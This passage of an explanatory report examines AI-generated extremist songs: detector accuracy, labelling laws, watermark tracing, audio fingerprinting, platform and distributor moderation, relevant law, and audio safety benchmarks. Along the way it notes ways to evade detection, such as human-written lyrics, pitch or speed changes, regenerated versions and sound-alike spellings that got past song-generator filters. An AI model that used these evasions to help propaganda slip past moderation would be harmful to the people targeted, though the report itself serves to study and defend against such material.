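
They trained it on 7,190 songs in nine languages, about half made by humans and half with both AI-written lyrics and Suno audio. Each score below is the average of two shares, the human songs and the AI songs that the detector classified correctly, so guessing would score 50 percent.

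| Songs tested | Detector using sound alone | Detector using lyrics and voice |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Suno songs | 97.4% | 94.9% |
| Length stretched | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Equalisation changed | 79.4% | 94.0% |
| Noise added | 77.4% | 93.9% |
| Echo added | 80.7% | 94.1% |
| Pitch changed | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Udio songs, without retraining | 56.9% | 87.9% |

The detector that uses lyrics is slightly worse on clean songs and much steadier on everything else. But extremists could defeat it without technical skill by writing their own lyrics. When Suno generated songs from human-written lyrics, the voice part of the system distinguished them from real ones no better than chance, and the text part scored about 65 percent.

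Lopes found that most of the 4chan users making propaganda songs had chatbots write their lyrics, so this method might catch many of their songs. It would be less useful against old racist songs set to new music. It might also mislabel a human band's recording as AI-generated because a chatbot wrote the lyrics.

Detector scores from different studies can't safely be compared. *ArtifactBench* (2026) points out that researchers use different training songs, clip lengths and thresholds, so a higher published score doesn't necessarily mean a better detector. It also cites evidence that detectors do worse on music in real television broadcasts, where people may be talking over the song.

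False alarms are a bigger problem for detectors than for watermarks. In the best clean tests, detectors wrongly flagged roughly one human-made track in a thousand. At that rate, a detector would produce 100,000 false alarms in 100 million human-made tracks. Dugelay and colleagues warn that false alarms could do lasting damage to musicians' income and reputation, and recommend that a person review the evidence before a platform acts. According to the European code, such detection is not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements by itself.

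Deezer nevertheless uses its live detector on a large scale. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reported the company's figures in July 2026. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported that by October the service had detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks and excluded them from its recommendations. Deezer also promised to add a switch before the end of the year that would let users remove AI music from their searches.

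*Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms* (Dent, 2026) describes a free Deezer tool that checks people's playlists on rival services for AI music. Deezer also licenses its detector to the industry and signed an agreement with Sacem, the French royalty agency, in January, according to *Deezer launches free AI music detector across major streaming platforms* (The News International, 2026).

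### Labelling rules in December 2026

Several places now legally require AI companies to mark what their systems generate. The laws differ in whom they cover and whether listeners will notice the mark.

| Rule | Start date | Main duty for music |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Generators must add marks that software can read |
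| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | People and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Generators must add a label people can notice and a hidden one; platforms must check for them |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, with duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027 | Large generators must add a hidden mark and offer a free detector |

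A late change to the EU law gave existing systems until December to comply, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Suno launched v6 in September, so v6 may not have had the extra time, depending on whether a new model counts as a new system. Either way, the deadline has now passed. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026).

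Signing the code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) names Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories, and its list of 18 November also includes the voice-cloning company Resemble AI. Suno, Udio and ElevenLabs are not on the list, so they must show in some other way that they comply with the law. ElevenLabs may be further along than its absence suggests, since *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists it among the companies working with Google on tools such as SynthID.

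The duty to tell listeners is much narrower than the duty to add hidden marks. It applies to deepfakes, which the EU law defines as AI-made or AI-altered sound or imagery that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic. A song in a politician's cloned voice could easily qualify, but an original song in a generic voice may not. The code asks for a short spoken disclaimer at the start of an audio deepfake, though the law allows a less intrusive notice for plainly artistic or satirical works.

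Reed Smith says a realistic portrait of an invented person can count as a deepfake under the Commission's final guidelines, so new videos of Danny Bones might need a label if people in the EU can watch them. Videos made before 2 August 2026 don't need one. Someone who makes racist songs as a hobby often won't have to label them, because the duty generally applies to professional use. Garina noted that the draft guidelines might still cover an individual who publicly spreads a deepfake about a matter of public interest.

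Open-weight models are a further gap. In its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026), WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video and technology, urged the code's drafters to require marking in the models themselves. It warned that people spreading disinformation could otherwise use open models unhindered. The final code encourages but does not require developers to build watermarking into their models. Developers of open-source systems need only advise users in the documentation against removing metadata, whereas other companies must prohibit it.

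China puts more responsibility on platforms. They must label a file as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it that way, as possibly AI-generated if the metadata is missing but the uploader says the file is AI-generated, and as suspected AI-generated if they find only traces of AI. These three levels are a sensible way to express uncertainty, which a plain "AI" badge can't do. The audible notice for audio files can be speech or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

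California's law covers generators with more than a million monthly users, which should include Suno. They must let users add a visible or audible label, but users don't have to add one. From January, large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms must look for hidden provenance data and show users what they find.

Streaming services also have labelling schemes, most of which depend on honest disclosure. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would display industry-standard credits in which record labels and distributors can state whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. YouTube requires uploaders to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content. Deezer tags music that its detector identifies as AI-generated, whether or not the uploader discloses it.

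### Do labels change listeners' minds?

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported in November that 80 percent of 9,000 people surveyed in eight countries agreed that all AI music should be labelled. Nearly three-quarters of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated songs in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data suggested that 57 percent of people had at least one. Labels would evidently tell many listeners something new, but these figures don't show whether a label makes a song less persuasive.

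Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, tested news headlines on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, even when the headlines were true. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Most participants believed what they were told, but the messages changed opinions by similar amounts in every group.

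These results can both be right, because the source matters when readers can't check a headline's claim, but they can judge an argument for themselves. A label might therefore reduce the influence of a song that falsely blames Muslims for the Southport attack, but it would probably have less effect on one that calls for deportations. Neither experiment used music, though, and people may pay less attention to a label when they are enjoying a tune.

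Danny Bones's audience kept growing after reporters revealed that he was an AI creation. Some fans may enjoy seeing an artificial singer offend people they want offended.

WITNESS worries that inconsistent labelling will affect how much people trust material without a label. Some listeners may assume that an unlabelled song is by a real musician drawing on real experience, which could help a propagandist who has removed the label. White power bands could also advertise the absence of an AI label as proof of the authenticity they have always claimed.

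How a platform treats labelled songs may matter more than the label. When Deezer stops recommending an AI song, fewer people come across it by chance, whatever they think of AI. But this affects harmless AI songs as much as racist ones, and doesn't affect racist songs made by people. More than half of Deezer's new uploads are AI-generated, so being AI-generated is very weak evidence that a song is extremist.

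### Tracing a song to an account

Provenance is more useful to investigators, who want to know who made a song and whether the same people made others. For example, if watermarks traced most of the pro-Russian war songs in Terrecon's catalogue to a few accounts, an organised campaign would look much more likely. The same evidence could show whether 4chan's thousands of posts about propaganda songs come from many users or only a few.

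A watermark can carry a song number instead of a name, and the company that generated the song can look up that number in its records to find the account that requested it. The company can also use audio fingerprints to compare a song from social media with stored copies of its output. But the account may lead only to a disposable email address, and its owner may have had no part in distributing the song.

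Putting account numbers into the watermark can falsely link a song to an account. Suppose the 32-bit message in the earlier example identified one of a million accounts. An unmarked song would have about a 1 in 104,000 chance of matching any particular account, so it would match around ten of the million by chance. A system used to accuse people needs much longer messages and a second form of evidence, such as a stored copy of the song.

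Marks can also mislead investigators if someone copies a watermark from a generated song onto a genuine recording, for instance to make a politician's real remarks look fake. Under the European code, companies should test whether watermarks can be copied as well as removed. Investigators who find a mark should therefore look for other evidence before concluding that the recording was generated.

Tracing also reduces privacy, mostly for people who have done nothing wrong. A company that can identify who made a terrorist song can also identify who made a song mocking a president. A Russian who generates an anti-war song could go to prison if their account record leaked.

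EU rules are meant to establish a song's origin without identifying its maker. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that under the Commission's guidelines companies shouldn't process information about the creator to mark content. The code creates no general duty to record prompts, and companies that log their output must limit how long they keep it. Detectors mustn't keep copies of what people submit. California's law similarly forbids the public detector from revealing personal data hidden in a file.

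China's measures, by contrast, let a user ask for a song without a noticeable label, but the company must then keep records for at least six months of who received it. Those records would help the police trace dissidents as well as propaganda.

If each song carried a number that only the company could link to an account, and the company released the account only under a court order, most users would be protected and investigators would still have a way to trace the maker. It is harder to decide how long the company should keep the record. Deleting it after a few months would limit the damage from a leak, but the Russian artillery song collected its two million views over two years, so investigators might need the record for longer.

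## What can platforms and the law do once a song is released?

Identifying who made a song doesn't remove the copies that other people have already posted. That is up to the companies that host them and the distributors that deliver songs to streaming services. Courts and police can compel removal in some countries, but most of the AI-generated songs described so far are lawful in at least some of the places where people hear them, so company rules determine the outcome far more often than court rulings do.

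### How a platform recognises a recording

A platform that removes a song usually wants to find the other copies too. It can look for them with an audio fingerprint, which describes the sound of the song. A hash of the file, like the one in a C2PA record, won't find copies in other formats, because converting the song changes the hash completely. The best-known fingerprinting method is the one behind Shazam, the app that identifies songs playing nearby.

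The software first makes a spectrogram of the recording and keeps only the peaks, the points where one frequency is stronger than everything around it. Peaks tend to survive compression and background noise. The software then pairs each peak with several that follow soon afterwards, and turns each pair into a small hash made of the first peak's frequency, the second peak's frequency and the time between them.

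Suppose a banned song has a peak at 1,200 hertz, 62.0 seconds after it starts, and another at 1,850 hertz 0.6 seconds later. The database stores the hash (1,200, 1,850, 0.6) with the song's name and the time, 62.0 seconds. Someone then posts a 15-second clip that begins one minute into the song. The same pair now occurs 2.0 seconds into the clip, but its hash hasn't changed. The software looks it up, finds the banned song and perhaps a few others that happen to contain the same pair, and calculates an offset for each:

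offset = time in the stored recording − time in the clip = 62.0 − 2.0 = 60.0 seconds

If the clip comes from the banned song, many other pairs will give the same offset of 60 seconds. Accidental matches give scattered offsets. A few dozen pairs that agree are enough to identify the song, even if somebody is talking over it.

Changing the speed defeats the simple version of this method. If the song is played 10 percent faster, the first peak moves from 1,200 to 1,320 hertz, the second moves from 1,850 to 2,035, and the gap shrinks to about 0.55 seconds, so the hash is different. Some newer systems store ratios instead, because changing the speed doesn't affect them (2,035 ÷ 1,320 is the same as 1,850 ÷ 1,200).

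A newly generated version of the same lyrics is much harder to detect, because the peaks in a fingerprint come from one performance. Given the same words again, a song generator produces a different melody, voice and drum hits, so almost none of the pairs of peaks match. 4chan users have turned one set of hateful lyrics into rock, country, pop and classical versions. Each of those four recordings needs its own fingerprint, and a platform can't fingerprint a recording it has never received. To find the new versions, it would have to transcribe the singing and compare the words.

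| What someone uploads | File hash | Audio fingerprint | Transcribed lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identical file | Finds it | Finds it | Usually finds it |
| A converted file or short clip | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it if the clip has enough words |
| A sped-up copy | Misses it | Depends on the system | Often finds it |
| Only the instrumental intro | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| The same lyrics, newly generated | Misses it | Misses it | Usually finds it |
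| The same message in new words | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### Shared databases of terrorist content

A fingerprint is more useful if several companies have it. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs the main industry scheme. When one member identifies a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to a shared database, and the others can look for matches on their services. Each company still decides what to remove.

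The database began with images and videos, and GIFCT later added other material such as attackers' manifestos. Public descriptions of the database cover sound in much less detail, and it is unclear how far members share fingerprints of audio alone. Video matching is a poor substitute because the common open-source tools compare the pictures. They would miss an Islamic State nasheed taken from a propaganda film and set to photographs of a sunset.

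Even if the database fully covered audio, it would probably exclude most white power songs, because it has concentrated on groups that the United Nations lists as terrorist and on material connected with particular attacks. A song that praises the Christchurch murderer might qualify, but an ordinary racist parody wouldn't. Widening the criteria would catch more of these songs, but it would also make mistakes much more serious, because one company's wrong entry can lead to removals on many services and outsiders can't inspect the list.

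### Sounds that anyone on TikTok can reuse

When someone uploads a video to TikTok with its own soundtrack, the platform registers the audio as an "original sound" under that user's name. Anyone can then press a button to use the same sound in a new video. This helps songs spread and stay in use after the original post is gone.

In *The 'original sounds' of terrorist leaders*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Ayad (2024) searched TikTok for the names of al-Qaeda and Islamic State ideologues over three days in June 2024. He found 55 videos with more than 1.1 million views in total. Another 230 videos reused their audio and gained 663,793 more views. The most popular source, used in 89 other videos, was part of a speech followed by an Islamic State nasheed. Speeches combined with nasheeds were generally among the most likely to spread.

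Three of the 55 videos (about 5 percent) were gone by the end of the search, and 12 (22 percent) were gone by 3 July. But every video that used the sound from one of those 12 was still online. These were copies of known recordings, and matching such copies is the one task that audio fingerprinting does well, so the failure is unlikely to be technical. TikTok either didn't compare the sounds or didn't act on the matches.

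About 64 of the people who reused the audio showed no other sign of supporting either group. One put a speech by the Islamic State's former leader over baby photos, and a mechanic posed with cars while another terrorist's words played. The uploaders had often given the sounds innocuous titles, and some users probably didn't know who was speaking. An automatic ban would be unfair to such people. It would be fairer to remove the sound and leave their accounts alone.

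*Malicious earworms and useful memes* (Geboers and Bösch, 2025) examines far-right posts around the state elections in eastern Germany on 1 September 2024. It follows two older racist songs, neither AI-generated, whose lyrics describe or call for killing. With the first song, users played only the instrumental intro and invited others to say what came next, a popular and usually harmless TikTok game. Videos using the second song included the lyrics. Geboers and Bösch collected the posts in late August and checked twice whether they were still online.

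| Posts | Still online in early October | Still online in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Intro only, with coded images | 85% | 75% |
| Intro only, with hateful text | 66% | 53% |
| Hateful lyrics, all posts | 89% | 86% |
| Hateful lyrics, with hateful text as well | 65% | 59% |

The groups are small, with 65 posts in the first row and 38 in the second. Users also delete their own posts, and TikTok's public records of its decisions don't identify individual videos, so Geboers and Bösch couldn't tell how many of these disappearances were removals. TikTok may have removed fewer posts than the table suggests. Still, posts with hateful writing on them disappeared much more often, whereas singing about killing immigrants seems to have made hardly any difference.

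Few people saw most of these posts. Those using the first song averaged 1,821 plays and those using the second 1,457, compared with 73,352 for a set of posts under a fascist hashtag, many of which used mainstream hits. Geboers and Bösch suspect that TikTok was keeping the two songs out of its personalised feed. This limits the audience, but also means the posts reach mainly people who like them and won't report them. The posts remained easy to find by searching. In a search from a new account, the first racist use of the music game was the ninth result.

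Fingerprints don't help when the music itself is harmless. Most of the fascist accounts in the study gathered around ordinary pop songs, including the Gigi D'Agostino track that far-right Germans had adopted. In related work that Geboers and Bösch cite, only three of 36 accounts that set motorbike videos to a far-right tune were clearly fascist. Huether (2026), in *Sonic Contagion and the Typologies of Hate on TikTok*, describes an AI-generated video in which Donald Trump throws a tiny Volodymyr Zelensky into the air to Strauss's "Radetzky March". She considers the clip antisemitic mockery, but that is no reason for TikTok to block the march. So moderators have to judge the sound, picture and caption together.

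Both studies date from before or around late 2024, when TikTok's guidelines began mentioning coded "audio trends". Its software may also have improved since then.

### Four platforms and one rapper

In early 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked several platforms about the AI-generated rapper Danny Bones, and each reached a different decision. TikTok banned the account for hateful content. Instagram removed several videos under its hate speech rules but kept the account. YouTube left up the videos that reporters had pointed out but labelled them as synthetic. Spotify had people review the tracks, found no breach, and said the artist could earn money there.

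None of the three video platforms had acted before the reporters contacted them. By then the TikTok posts had millions of views. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found in TikTok's advertising records that a supporter had paid TikTok to promote a Danny Bones video in February, only weeks before the company banned the rapper.

Spotify's decision is easier to defend than a comparison with TikTok's suggests, because the songs are milder than the videos. Spotify has also been fairly consistent. It has roughly separated incitement and open Nazism, which it removes, from hostile politics such as songs against immigration, which it has left up. In 2023 it removed songs whose lyrics reportedly urged rocket attacks on Tel Aviv, according to Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Spotify removes songs allegedly calling for “death of Israel”* (2023). When the American rapper Ye released a song praising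 Hitler in May 2025, Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube banned it, as Brussels Signal's *Hate speech or free speech?* (2025) reported.

The same record shows how much Spotify can miss without outside help. After ADL identified 40 white supremacist artists on the service in 2022, Spotify said it had removed more than 12,000 podcast episodes and 19,000 playlists, but only 160 tracks and nearly 20 albums, according to GNET. The small number of tracks may mean that there were few to remove, or that Spotify found songs harder to judge than text such as playlist titles and descriptions, which software can search.

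A ban on the large streaming services also does little if other platforms carry the song. Ye's track had millions of views on X within a day. Huether found its 25-second chorus circulating on TikTok in clips and remixes, including one laid over a video of Orthodox Jews dancing at a wedding. Ye is world-famous, so a song by an unknown propagandist might not survive a ban as well.

### Who removed the Dutch song?

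Critics of the AI-generated Dutch song against asylum centres asked Spotify to remove it, but Spotify refused, saying the song broke none of its rules, according to Pulse Z. A few days later the song disappeared from Spotify and YouTube, just after a rival song had beaten it to the top of the chart. Many people assumed the platforms had given in.

Ad Valvas' *Students beat AI song with Sophie Straat* reported that the song's maker denied removing it and suspected that hackers had. Spotify said that DistroKid, the American company that had distributed the song, had withdrawn it. There was some sign of tampering, since the artist's name on the release had briefly changed and a taunt had appeared in the credits. But Dutch trade press also reported that DistroKid had stopped working with the song's maker.

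These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. DistroKid almost certainly sent the instruction, because a streaming service knows which supplier has withdrawn a track. Its reason has not been established. The company may have objected to the song, reacted to suspicious activity on the account, or followed an instruction from someone who had broken into the account. Spotify's decision to keep the song made little difference, because DistroKid, a company most listeners had never heard of, could remove it from every service at once.

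### Distributors as gatekeepers

Musicians generally can't upload songs to Spotify or Apple Music directly. They use a paid or free distributor, which delivers the recording under the artist's name. A distributor could therefore stop a racist song before it reaches any streaming service, at least if it knew what the song contained and who had sent it.

A streaming platform often doesn't know who sent it a song. In *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, Maiberg (2026) describes generating a song with Udio in September 2026 and releasing it on the official pages of Lathe of Heaven, a Brooklyn punk band, without the band's knowledge. It appeared on Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music. Udio doesn't allow downloads, so he presumably captured the audio some other way, which suggests that the rule does little to hinder a determined user. Maiberg found that neither the distributors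 nor the streaming services took responsibility for the loophole.

Fraudsters have been releasing songs under other artists' names for some time. The indie band Here We Go Magic had released nothing since 2015 when a "new single" appeared under its name, and its singer found out from puzzled fans, according to Michigan Public's *Your favorite band has a new single?* (2025). The usual motive is royalties, but a propagandist could do the same to reach a popular band's followers, some of whom would get a notification about the song.

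Copyright checks would miss an AI-generated extremist song. DistroKid has worked with the audio identification firm Audible Magic since 2019 (Cooke, *Distrokid allies with Audible Magic to tackle unofficial uploads*, 2019). That helps it notice when someone uploads another person's recording, but a newly generated track has no existing recording to match. Spotify has been testing a feature that lets artists approve releases before they appear on their pages, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). The feature protects only artists who turn it on, and it doesn't affect someone who releases a racist song under a new name.

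Verifying the identity of everyone who releases music would make it harder for a banned propagandist to return under a new name. It would also create a list of the real names of dissident musicians. Distributors could instead ask for proof of identity only when a new release claims to be by an existing artist, or when an account has already broken the rules.

Distributors also make the opposite mistake and reject songs that oppose extremism. In Vice's *My surprisingly difficult quest*, a musician describes how RouteNote, a free distributor, turned down a song about punching a Nazi in the face. The musician first guessed that software had misread it. A strict rule against violence would cover the song, since it does advocate a punch, but people who ask for the removal of neo-Nazi music hardly have songs like this in mind.

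Campaigns against AI spam create a similar risk on a larger scale. Spotify has removed 75 million tracks that it identified as AI-generated slop or spam and kept another 50 million out of its recommendations, according to Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*. Music Business Worldwide gives the same figure for a Spotify announcement in September 2025, so it is unclear how many of these removals were new. Gouveia (2026), in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, complains that human musicians are losing their songs too, because the software can't tell their work from AI-generated music. The complaint is plausible, but his article is an angry blog post that gives no error rate. These campaigns aren't aimed at hate, and a single popular racist song with real listeners doesn't look like spam.

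### Fewer recommendations and no royalties

Broderick McDonald, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that instead of removing a song, platforms could show it to fewer people, add a warning, let users attach notes or stop paying for it. He also said "audio is still the hardest form of content to moderate effectively".

Downranking is probably the most effective measure. People who look for a downranked song can still find it, but the platform won't recommend it to a teenager who wanted something else. The TikTok studies suggest that this works only if the platform also downranks the song in search results. Platforms can also use downranking as an excuse not to look any further. The posts Geboers and Bösch followed were calls for murder set to music, and a low play count doesn't justify keeping such posts up.

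Cutting off payment has a limited effect on most of these songs. The Dutch song had earned a little over €3,300 from streams by 3 November 2025, or very roughly €3 per thousand plays. At that rate, the roughly 500,000 Spotify streams that Williamson and colleagues had counted for Danny Bones by August 2026 would be worth about €1,500. Losing that would bother someone who makes hateful songs for money, but people who make them for a cause would carry on, and could still sell T-shirts. The Danny Bones channel keeps posting on YouTube even though YouTube doesn't pay it.

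A better argument for withholding payment is that a company shouldn't share its income with people who make racist propaganda. This applies whether or not the propagandist notices the missing money.

These milder measures can also be harder to challenge than removal, because a musician may never learn about them. The EU's Digital Services Act deals with this by treating demotion and loss of payment much like removal. A platform must normally tell the user what it has done and why, and large platforms must offer an appeal.

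### What the law forbids

Using AI to make a song makes little difference to whether it is illegal, because the main laws concern what a recording contains and what someone does with it. Countries differ a great deal in how dangerous a song has to be before it is illegal.

| Law | When it covers a song | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content (2021) | The song solicits or advocates terrorist offences, for instance by glorifying attacks in a way that risks causing more | The host must remove it within an hour of an official order |
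| UK Public Order Act 1986, section 21 | The recording is threatening, abusive or insulting, and the distributor intends to stir up racial hatred or is likely to | Up to seven years in prison |
| Germany's index of harmful media | The song could harm minors, for instance by inciting violence or racial hatred | No advertising, and no access for minors |
| US incitement test (*Brandenburg v. Ohio*, 1969) | The song is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to | The government may punish it |

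The EU regulation explicitly includes sound recordings, and it applies to any company that offers a hosting service in the EU. It exempts material shared for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, and it doesn't cover private messages. It would clearly cover the 4chan song urging lonely people to attack crowds. Companies that persistently ignore removal orders risk fines of up to 4 percent of their worldwide turnover. But each order applies only to the exact web address listed in it. A new upload elsewhere needs another order, and authorities could spend a long time sending them if users kept generating new versions. Services that terrorists use heavily must take further measures, but they can choose which.

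British law targets whoever distributes or plays the recording, whether or not they wrote it. This suits AI-generated songs, whose makers are often anonymous. The test is stricter for religion than for race. The words must be threatening, and prosecutors must prove that the person intended to stir up hatred. Songs that insult people for being Muslim are therefore much harder to prosecute than songs that insult people for their race, which matters for a character like Danny Bones. Prosecutors also need the Attorney General's consent, and sometimes choose a simpler offence. In 2018 a London court convicted Alison Chabloz over songs mocking Holocaust survivors, under a law against sending grossly offensive messages over a public network.

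The German index is closer to an age restriction than to a ban. Adults can still buy many indexed albums, but shops can't display them and services can't offer them to minors. The restrictions also apply to works that are wholly or essentially the same in content as an indexed one. A new recording of indexed lyrics, such as one made with a song generator, could therefore already be restricted, although no audio fingerprint would find it. Openly inciting hatred against an ethnic group is a separate crime. In 2003, Berlin judges convicted the members of the neo-Nazi band Landser of forming a criminal organisation and sent its singer to prison for more than three years.

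American law protects nearly all of these songs. A song counts as incitement only if its maker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking, and in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) the Supreme Court held that calling for lawbreaking at some indefinite time isn't enough. People hear a recording days or years after it is made, so a song will rarely meet this test. Even the song urging terrorist attacks might be lawful, since it gives no time or place. In the 1990s the family of a murdered Texas policeman sued over a Tupac Shakur album that the killer had been playing, and the judge ruled that the music wasn't incitement. A song that threatens particular people can lose protection under a separate exception.

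The American test limits the government, not private companies such as Spotify. A company in the United States may remove any lawful song it dislikes, and federal law largely shields it from lawsuits over the removal.

### The trial of Simon Bikindi

The most serious case about songs so far concerned the Rwandan singer Simon Bikindi. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda tried him on charges that included inciting genocide through three songs that RTLM and other stations had broadcast. The prosecution argued that the songs presented the Tutsi as the enemy of the Hutu, and that this amounted to a call to kill the Tutsi.

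In December 2008 the judges accepted much of this, finding that two of the songs encouraged Hutu to unite against the Tutsi and that propagandists had used them in 1994 to incite people to attack and kill. They also accepted that a song could in principle be direct and public incitement to genocide. But Bikindi had written all three songs before 1994, and the judges acquitted him on them because they didn't think the prosecution had proved that he meant them as a call to genocide when he composed them, or that he had any part in broadcasting them during the killing.

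The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda convicted the singer Simon Bikindi for words he spoke over a loudspeaker in late June 1994. He was driving in a convoy along a road in western Rwanda and told the Hutu to exterminate the Tutsi. The tribunal sentenced him to 15 years, and the appeal judges upheld the sentence in 2010.

His lyrics were so full of allusion and history that the judges needed expert witnesses to explain what listeners would have understood, but his words over the loudspeaker were clear without explanation. Vague lyrics help a song recruit strangers, and they also help its author in court. The case also distinguishes the person who makes a song from the people who play it at a dangerous moment. The same difficulty will arise with AI-generated songs. One person types the words, another posts the result, and a third may play it to a crowd outside a hotel full of refugees.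 The third person is the most likely to have committed a crime, and the company that ran the generator is the furthest from the event.

### Should platforms remove lawful songs?

The case against removing songs is strongest when they are about politics. The Dutch song was about one of the main issues in an election campaign, and one lawyer thought it stayed just within Dutch law because its lyrics were so vague. If Spotify had removed it a week before the vote, a foreign company would have decided which side of a national argument could have a hit. People who would have welcomed that might object if a company removed anti-war songs.

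Police and platforms can also cooperate quietly to remove music. In 2022 London's police asked Meta to review a track by the drill rapper Chinx (OS), which they thought might provoke gang violence. Meta removed it from Instagram, and its matching software then deleted further copies more than a hundred times. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions, ruled that there was too little evidence of a threat. It also learned that in one year the police had made 286 requests to online services about drill music, and that 255 had led to removals. The same method would work on white power music, but also on any other song that officials disliked.

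Other people responded to the Dutch song without removing it, by pushing Sophie Straat's song above it in the chart. Ad Valvas reported that applications to volunteer with the Dutch Council for Refugees also rose. Removing songs also gives white power promoters more bans to advertise as proof of persecution.

Nobody has a right to a place on Spotify, as defenders of removals usually point out, and an anti-immigrant singer whom Spotify turns away can still post songs on a website. But a handful of services account for most listening, and a distributor can cut the singer off from nearly all of them at once, which weakens the argument.

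A better reply is that a song joking about gas chambers degrades Jews even if it converts no listeners, so the lack of evidence about persuasion doesn't count against removing it. Platforms also aren't neutral when they leave such songs up, because their software already selects which songs millions of people hear next, and a company that recommends a racist song is doing more than tolerating it. Counter-songs worked in the Netherlands because a large part of the public was willing to join in, which a small minority insulted by a song can't rely on.

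On balance, platforms have good reason to remove songs that call for violence, promote terrorist groups or openly demean people for their race or religion, even where such songs are lawful. Songs that attack a policy should stay up, even if they are ugly. For songs in between, which include much of the Danny Bones material, keeping them out of recommendations and paying nothing for them seems better than deleting them, because the platform can easily reverse the decision if it is wrong. That is fair only if the platform tells the musician what it has done and lets them ask for a human review. The reviewer should listen to the song and check the video and caption that go with it.

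## Why does audio safety lag behind text safety?

Companies have fewer software tools to help reviewers check songs than to moderate text. The gap is smaller for speech, where tools have improved a good deal since 2024. There are still very few public tests of whether safeguards for songs work.

### Is audio really behind?

Researchers can use any of several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, to measure how often a language model produces harmful text. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists nine safety datasets that it describes as predominantly text-only, and about half a dozen for audio. The audio datasets tend to cover a single type of risk or to convert risks already studied in text into speech.

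Their own benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, is broader. It draws on the published rules of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, and has over 10,000 clips in 17 languages. Some clips combine a risky voice with risky words, such as terrorist content in a celebrity's cloned voice. Others contain sounds such as gunfire or screams, and a third group comes from tests of ElevenLabs' voice generation, but none of these groups is about singing.

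Kang and colleagues asked AI models that accept audio to judge the clips, and compared the models with their own filter, AudioGuard. For speech, an answer counted as correct only if it was right about both the voice and the words.

| Test | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio | AudioGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 35.7% | 28.9% | 83.2% |
| AudioSafetyBench, other sounds | 74.9% | 72.0% | 87.6% |
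| Nemotron, an earlier test of harmful speech | 90.0% | 89.4% | 91.3% |

Gemini 3 did well on the earlier test. On the AudioSafetyBench speech clips, it was right about the voice 35.7 percent of the time, the same as its overall score. So it seems to have had little trouble with the words, and its mistakes were mostly about who was speaking.

These results probably exaggerate the weakness of the general models. Kang and colleagues kept only the unsafe clips whose transcripts ordinary text moderation had failed to flag, so the test was bound to be hard for any system that relies on words. Some of the figures also conflict. On the ElevenLabs clips, AudioGuard judged the sound correctly 79 percent of the time but judged both the sound and the words correctly 89 percent of the time, which is impossible if accuracy was measured the same way in both cases.

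The gap is clearer in ready-made moderation tools. In November 2026, OpenAI's free moderation tool for developers accepted text and images but not audio. Its hate categories apply only to text, so a racist picture sent without any words gets a hate score of zero.

At least one free tool accepts sound directly. Roblox, an online gaming platform, developed it for players' voice chat, and ROOST, which promotes open-source safety tools, says it scores speech in 30 languages for problems that include discriminatory language. It catches 61 percent of violations when it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless speech, according to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). The invented lyric filter in the earlier example caught 95 percent at the same false-alarm rate, so that example was generous compared with real voice moderation.

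Companies also publish more about the safety of their text models than their music models. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* gives the results of automated safety tests, including a change of 3.9 percentage points from the previous model on text. That figure doesn't show how often the new model fails, but Google DeepMind doesn't publish even a comparable figure for Lyria 3. Disclosure about speech models falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, the safety document for a family of voice models, describes new tests based on real recordings from users who agreed to share them, but OpenAI transcribes the recordings before it tests how the model responds.

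Journalists have done most of the outside testing of song generators. The tests of sound-alike spellings in 2024 and of Suno's copyright filter in 2026 both found weaknesses, but neither was large enough to give a reliable failure rate.

The public evidence on songs is well behind the evidence on text. The safeguards themselves are probably behind too, but this is less certain because a company could have a good filter without disclosing it. Google's specialist teams looked for weaknesses in Lyria 3 before its release and presumably recorded what they found.

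### What a transcript leaves out

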